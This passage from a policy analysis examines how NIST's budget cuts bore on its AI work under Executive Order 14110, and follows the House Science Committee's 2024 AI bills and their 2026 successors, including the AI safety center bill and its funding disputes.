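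These figures allow a rough test of the overload argument. If NIST had spent the full $10 million on the institute, it would also have needed up to $8.5 million a year for its vulnerability database, discussed below, and $3.8 million for the forensic center, for a total of up to $22.3 million. Undoing the $33 million cut would have paid for all three and left more than $10 million. At this scale, the cut was a bigger problem for NIST than the institute was. Lucas's concern would have been hard to dismiss if NIST had had to run the institute at the $40.1 million the administration wanted without any new money.

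Some evidence suggests that AI had an advantage over other work at NIST. When NIST decided what to cut, it protected areas that Congress had named as priorities, including "critical and emerging technologies", among which Locascio counted AI. This left grants in less favored fields more exposed, though Congress had helped set those priorities. NIST also said it couldn't increase its investment in biotechnology, another priority, so priority status did not guarantee new money.

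NIST's buildings were in poor condition long before the executive order. About 63% of its research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition. NIST had stopped one radiation calibration service because it could not control temperature and other conditions in the laboratory well enough. Deferred maintenance exceeded $1.1 billion in fiscal 2023. New AI guidance added another expense for NIST to cover.

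The National Vulnerability Database is a public catalog of software flaws, to which NIST adds standardized details so that companies' security tools can find and rank the flaws automatically. In February 2024 NIST scaled back this work, and thousands of entries piled up. Lucas asked about the backlog in his first written question. The AI Safety Institute got its director that February, so the timing might suggest that AI work caused the cutback.

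But NIST did not mention AI when it explained the problem to the committee, and Lofgren blamed temporary budgets and the fiscal 2024 cut. NIST responded by hiring a contractor and moving money out of its reduced research budget. To help pay for this, its cybersecurity program did less work on government identity cards, limited grants to universities and sent fewer people to standards meetings. This fits a shortage of money better than displacement by AI, though it also shows how little spare capacity NIST had for any new assignment.

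### The deadlines and the late vision paper

NIST largely met the 270-day deadline. On July 26, 2024, it published final versions of the generative AI companion and the secure software companion. The Commerce Department released its plan for international standards the same day. The AI Safety Institute released its guidelines on preventing misuse of the most capable models only as a first draft.

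The record weakens Lucas's prediction about the deadlines, but it doesn't fully resolve his concern about quality. The best evidence on quality is that NIST kept some of the open process he had praised. In written answers, it told Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey that it was incorporating public comments into its draft guidance. It is difficult to know whether another year would have made the guidance much better, especially since NIST had no settled way to measure how well its original framework worked.

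Lucas also asked why the institute had taken until May 21, the day before the hearing, to release a vision paper on its mission and goals. NIST replied that the paper came out about three months after the director's appointment, and that the institute had needed the time to hire a team and consult people. That reply leaves out the three months between the institute's announcement and the appointment. Lucas's question is in some tension with his warning against rushing. A fair version of his view might be that the institute should have settled its goals early and then taken longer over the technical work.

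### Congress's share of the blame

Lofgren replied most directly to Lucas's worries about capacity when she told the May hearing that Congress had "not funded any real solutions" to NIST's maintenance problem, and that the decay was hurting morale and putting some employees in danger. Her criticism also applies to research, because Congress gave NIST several new responsibilities in the years before the order, then cut its budget just as the AI work began. Congress also passed the fiscal 2024 budget so late in the year that NIST had to find its savings mostly in grants, contracts and travel.

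Lucas could fairly answer that his committee did not control appropriations. The White House was also partly responsible. An executive order can assign work to NIST but cannot fund it, and Biden set the agency's deadlines before Congress had settled the year's budget. Section 13 of the order made all of the work "subject to the availability of appropriations".

The administration also did not request enough to repair NIST's buildings. Lucas cited a National Academies estimate that NIST needed $300 million to $400 million a year for existing problems, plus $120 million to $150 million to stop further deterioration. The total is at least $420 million a year, over $100 million more than the administration's fiscal 2025 request of $311.5 million.

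Lucas's own Congress therefore caused much of the shortage he described, but this doesn't make his warning wrong. A hiring freeze reduces an agency's capacity for new work no matter who is to blame. Congress's responsibility matters more for what should have happened next, because longer deadlines would have helped NIST with the AI guidance but would not have repaired a roof or restored a canceled grant.

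### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the US Code on CounselStack. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

NIST's budget problems continued after Biden's deadlines no longer applied. The House and Senate had proposed quite different budgets for NIST, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI. Congress then extended the fiscal 2024 cut through fiscal 2025, and NIST never received the $50 million for AI.

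The institute survived the order's revocation, but its staff were vulnerable. By February 2025 the administration was considering laying off federal employees still on probation, and Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. The institute continued under a new name, and in June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised its work with leading American AI companies and its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

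## The AI bills of September 2024

Lucas had spent much of the previous two years commenting on other people's AI policies. In September 2024 his committee approved nine AI bills of its own on September 11 and two more on September 25, each with sponsors from both parties. Most would have given new work to NIST or to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

Lucas cosponsored H.R. 9215 with Lofgren, H.R. 9403 with Valerie Foushee, and H.R. 9497. Asterisks mark these bills in the table, which is based on the House Science Committee's summaries. The last column shows what happened to each idea at a markup on June 25, 2026, according to the committee's record of the votes. By then Brian Babin had replaced Lucas as chairman.

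| Purpose | Bill | What it would do | At the June 2026 markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance and standards | H.R. 9197, Small Business AI Advancement Act | NIST writes AI resources for small businesses | Not on the agenda |
| | H.R. 9194, Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act | NIST supports standards for screening DNA and RNA orders | Not on the agenda |
| | H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act | NIST catalogs ways to document AI systems | Similar bill, H.R. 6461, approved 35–0 |
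| | H.R. 9497*, AI Advancement and Reliability Act | NIST sets up an AI center | Similar bill, H.R. 9363, approved 29–0 |
| | H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (September 25) | NIST adds AI flaws to its vulnerability database and studies incident reporting | Similar bill, H.R. 9333, approved 29–0 |
| Research computing | H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | NSF shares computing power and data with researchers | Returned as H.R. 2385, approved 29–0 |
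| | H.R. 9671, Department of Energy AI Act (September 25) | The Energy Department continues AI research at its laboratories | Not on the agenda |
| Education and workforce | H.R. 9211, LIFT AI Act | NSF funds AI teaching in schools | Returned as H.R. 5584, approved 34–1 |
| | H.R. 9215*, Workforce for AI Trust Act | NSF and NIST support training in trustworthy AI | Returned as H.R. 9334, approved 35–0 |
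| | H.R. 9402, NSF AI Education Act | NSF funds scholarships and college AI centers | Returned as H.R. 5351, approved 33–0 |
| | H.R. 9403*, Expanding AI Voices Act | NSF helps less wealthy colleges do AI research | Committee rejected an amendment to authorize the program |

The CREATE AI Act had 61 cosponsors besides its original ones. In support of the bill, Jay Obernolte said that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost over $100 million to train and the next generation of models might cost over $1 billion, so universities could soon be unable to afford the most advanced research. He wanted to keep them involved because they publish openly and review one another's work. In a December 2023 letter, he and Lucas had complained that too little AI safety research went through such review. The bill was a more practical response to that problem because it would give universities computing power.

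### Agreement before the meeting

The committee passed all nine bills on September 11 by voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "nay" and nobody records how each member voted. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) contains a transcript. Lofgren told members that the two parties had already agreed on every bill and amendment, and encouraged them to speak briefly. The committee got through the bills and ten amendments in about 90 minutes. Democrats offered all ten amendments. The committee adopted nine, and Haley Stevens withdrew the tenth, which concerned money for H.R. 9497.

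In October 2023 Lucas asked Congress to approach AI legislation "methodically and openly". The September markup only partly met that standard. The committee debated the bills in public, and both parties had helped to write them. But Obernolte formally introduced H.R. 9497 only two days before the vote, and the parties had bargained before the markup, so people watching it could not see what either side had given up.

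The consensus is also weak evidence that Democrats shared Lucas's view of regulation, because Lofgren could support these bills as preparation for regulation, while Lucas could support them as an alternative to it. Lofgren said H.R. 9466 was "not regulatory", but that AI might eventually need some regulation, which would have to draw on NIST's expertise. She defended the workforce bill partly because the country would need trained people once it had "standards and regulations".

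### Did the bills impose regulations?

Lucas said the September 11 bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements". One way to check this is to ask who would have to act under each of the NIST bills, and what would happen to anyone who refused. On this test he was right:

- **H.R. 9197:** NIST would have to write guidance on using AI. Mike Collins, the sponsor, called it voluntary, so a small business could ignore it without penalty.
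- **H.R. 9466:** NIST would have to study and publish ways of describing an AI system's training data, performance and risks. Jim Baird of Indiana, the sponsor, said the guidelines would have "no force of law behind them".
- **H.R. 9215:** The NIST part of this bill concerned guidance on training and professional certification. Lofgren did not describe any duty for employers or workers.
- **H.R. 9497:** NIST would have to set up a center if Congress provided the money. The text rules out new enforcement powers and any requirement for companies to share data.

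Lucas said the standard way of describing AI systems in H.R. 9466 would be like a nutrition label. The comparison is odd because the bill would let an AI company omit the description, while federal law requires nutrition labels on most packaged food. Those labels are useful to shoppers partly because a manufacturer can't leave one off when the numbers look bad.

Under H.R. 9194, NIST would bring together industry, universities, nonprofits and customers to agree on standards for nucleic acid screening, in which companies check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Yadira Caraveo of Colorado, who introduced the bill, said it also authorized money and required reports to Congress. Rich McCormick of Georgia, her Republican cosponsor, described the standards as voluntary, which would mean no penalty for a DNA company that skipped the check.

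But such a standard could become nearly compulsory through federal funding rules. Executive Order 14110 told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework. A supplier that wanted those customers would have had to screen, and NIST's standards could have helped determine what counted as screening. The burden would have come from the funding rules, so Lucas's description of H.R. 9194 still holds, though the effect on suppliers might have been much the same.

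The more serious problem with H.R. 9194 is that voluntary screening may not be enough. Employers have a reason to replace unreliable job-screening software, but someone trying to build a biological weapon would look for a supplier that does not screen orders. Even if most of the industry followed NIST's standard, one careless company could still fill the order. The standard would be worth having, because a good mandate would need one too, but the case for relying on guidance alone is unusually weak here.

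The incident-reporting bill, H.R. 9720, passes the same test as the others. According to the House Science Committee's summary, NIST would update its National Vulnerability Database to cover flaws in AI systems and study whether voluntary incident reporting is needed. Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) described a more active role for NIST, which would work with the Department of Homeland Security to support voluntary reporting. Under either description, a bank that found outsiders could trick its chatbot into revealing customers' account numbers could keep quiet without penalty.

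That is also the bill's main weakness. Companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason not to report them, so voluntary reports would probably give a skewed picture. Dewey Murdick had recommended incident reports to the committee in 2023. They could have supplied some of the knowledge Lucas wanted before regulation, but studying whether they were needed was a slow way to get it. The database also already had a backlog.

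The Energy Department bill, H.R. 9671, raises fewer such questions. Lucas told members that it would put into law work the department and its 17 national laboratories were already doing, according to the House Science Committee.

### The center in H.R. 9497

H.R. 9497 was the bill closest to the disputes of the previous year, because it would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law under a new name, the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. As introduced, the U.S. Congress's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) gave the center a list of things it could do:

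- measure what AI systems can and cannot do, and how this changes over time;
- research methods for testing AI systems, including red-teaming;
- help federal agencies manage AI risks;
- work with allies and international standards bodies.

NIST would also have had to support research on AI risks "across several timescales", including "demonstrable safety risks", and assess how AI might endanger economic or national security. This wording accommodated concerns about both present harms and more advanced systems. A section on scientific integrity, with anonymous ways to report violations, fits the concerns about rigor in the December 2023 letter. A consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups would have supported the center. Committee members added labor organizations to the bill, along with privacy and confidentiality as areas of focus. The section creating the center would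 have expired after six years.

One provision would have barred federal, state, local and Tribal agencies from using information that a company gave NIST for the center's work to regulate that company. If a developer let the center test a model and the tests showed that it could help people break into computer networks, a state regulator would have to find its evidence elsewhere. There is a reasonable argument for this, since companies might refuse voluntary tests if the results could be used against them. But the government could learn about a danger and be less able to act on it.

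The bill posed little threat to AI companies. The committee's page for *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the endorsers, but it also lists two advocacy groups, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The Senate Commerce Committee had already approved a more ambitious bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), from a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, sets the two side by side. Some of the main differences were:

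| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Deadline for setting it up | None | 90 days |
| Specialist hires outside normal rules | Up to 15, until 2029 | 30, until 2035 |
| Money | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | No amount |
| Shared testing program | None | Yes, with the Energy Department and NSF |
| Cooperation with China | No specific rule | Excluded from alliances until it met trade commitments |

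In FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*, a spokesperson for the committee's Republicans called the House version more "stripped down" and said that testbeds, a prize competition and international collaboration already fell under NIST's core activities. Democratic staff thought the biggest differences concerned the center's focus on safety and misuse, and expected that the two chambers could resolve them. The staff said they had drafted the bill with help from the institute's vision paper, which Lucas had criticized NIST for releasing so late.

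The Future of Life Institute preferred the House bill on some points, including its support for other agencies and its requirement for budget reports. But the institute thought that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what either body could achieve.

### The $10 million

Lofgren cosponsored H.R. 9497 and voted for it, but said at the markup that it "significantly underfunds the activities we are authorizing". Stevens withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's $10 million figure and let appropriators choose the amount. She said Britain had put over $100 million into its own institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. Both totals are much larger than $10 million, but they may cover several years, so they are not directly comparable with one year's authorization.

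Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for now. He said it matched the institute's fiscal 2024 funding and was double the $5 million NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. He said removing the figure would amount to "a blank check", but he was happy to discuss the right level later.

His reply has several problems. Past spending is a poor guide to what a new center needs, especially when NIST had just taken on the work. NIST had requested four times the bill's amount for the institute, and its answers to Lucas imply AI spending of about $8 million, not $5 million. The institute had just received another $10 million from a one-time federal technology fund, FedScoop reported. Lucas described the authorization as "$10 million per year", but the bill as introduced covers only fiscal 2025.

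"Blank check" is also an exaggeration. Without a figure in the bill, NIST could still spend only what appropriators gave it. Lucas's committee would have lost some influence over the amount, which is a fair reason to want a figure, but a higher ceiling would have preserved that influence equally well.

It is harder to say whether $10 million contradicts his warning in May that NIST's resources were "spread exceptionally thin". Keeping the center small might protect other programs if NIST had to pay for it from a fixed budget, as it did in fiscal 2024. H.R. 9497 also made the center conditional on appropriations. But if Lucas thought NIST had too little money for its AI work, the obvious remedy was to authorize more and press appropriators to provide it. Instead, his committee was giving NIST more tasks. Baird even presented it as a merit of H.R. 9466 that NIST would get no new funding for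 the study he wanted.

In June 2026 Obernolte, who had sponsored H.R. 9497, called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AI had advanced a great deal by then, and Lucas had defended $10 million only "at the present time". Still, Obernolte argued that the center would have too many responsibilities for the money, which is close to what Lofgren had said in 2024.

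### Dropping "safety" from the name

Lofgren was also disappointed that the bill renamed the AI Safety Institute. She accepted that its mission would not change, but thought a new name could cause confusion at home and abroad. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point, noting that counterparts in other countries used the word "safety". Lucas answered Lofgren's speech only with "we always work together" and did not defend the new name.

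The Trump administration dropped the word anyway. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that CAISI would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. NIST has since changed the name again, and its page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest name probably follows an executive order of September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

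Lofgren's worry about confusion was reasonable, though the names matter less than the testing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) itself seems to mix up the names. Its main text creates a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but the entry for the table of contents calls it the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

### After the markups

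H.R. 9497 never reached a floor vote. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists nothing after the committee's approval in its *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), on December 18. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later, as all unenacted bills do, so supporters had to start again.

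Four of the bills were reintroduced under the same titles, and the committee approved all four in June 2026. But it rejected two ideas that had passed easily in 2024. It voted down Foushee's attempt to authorize the NSF program behind H.R. 9403, the bill she had sponsored with Lucas, and Andrea Salinas's amendment to create up to eight college centers for AI, which had been part of the NSF education bill.

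Obernolte introduced the new bill for the center, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026. The U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lists Foushee and Babin among its sponsors. The substitute text that the committee took up a week later kept much of the 2024 approach. Companies would have their models tested voluntarily, the center would have no regulatory power, and governments could not use the information companies gave it to regulate those companies. But the text put more weight on national security, with classified tests where appropriate and comparisons between American models and those of foreign adversaries.

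The committee left the funding at $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Babin supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. For fiscal 2026, Congress had again provided up to $10 million. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

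H.R. 9720, which Obernolte cosponsored in 2024, left incident reporting voluntary. On July 23, 2026, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
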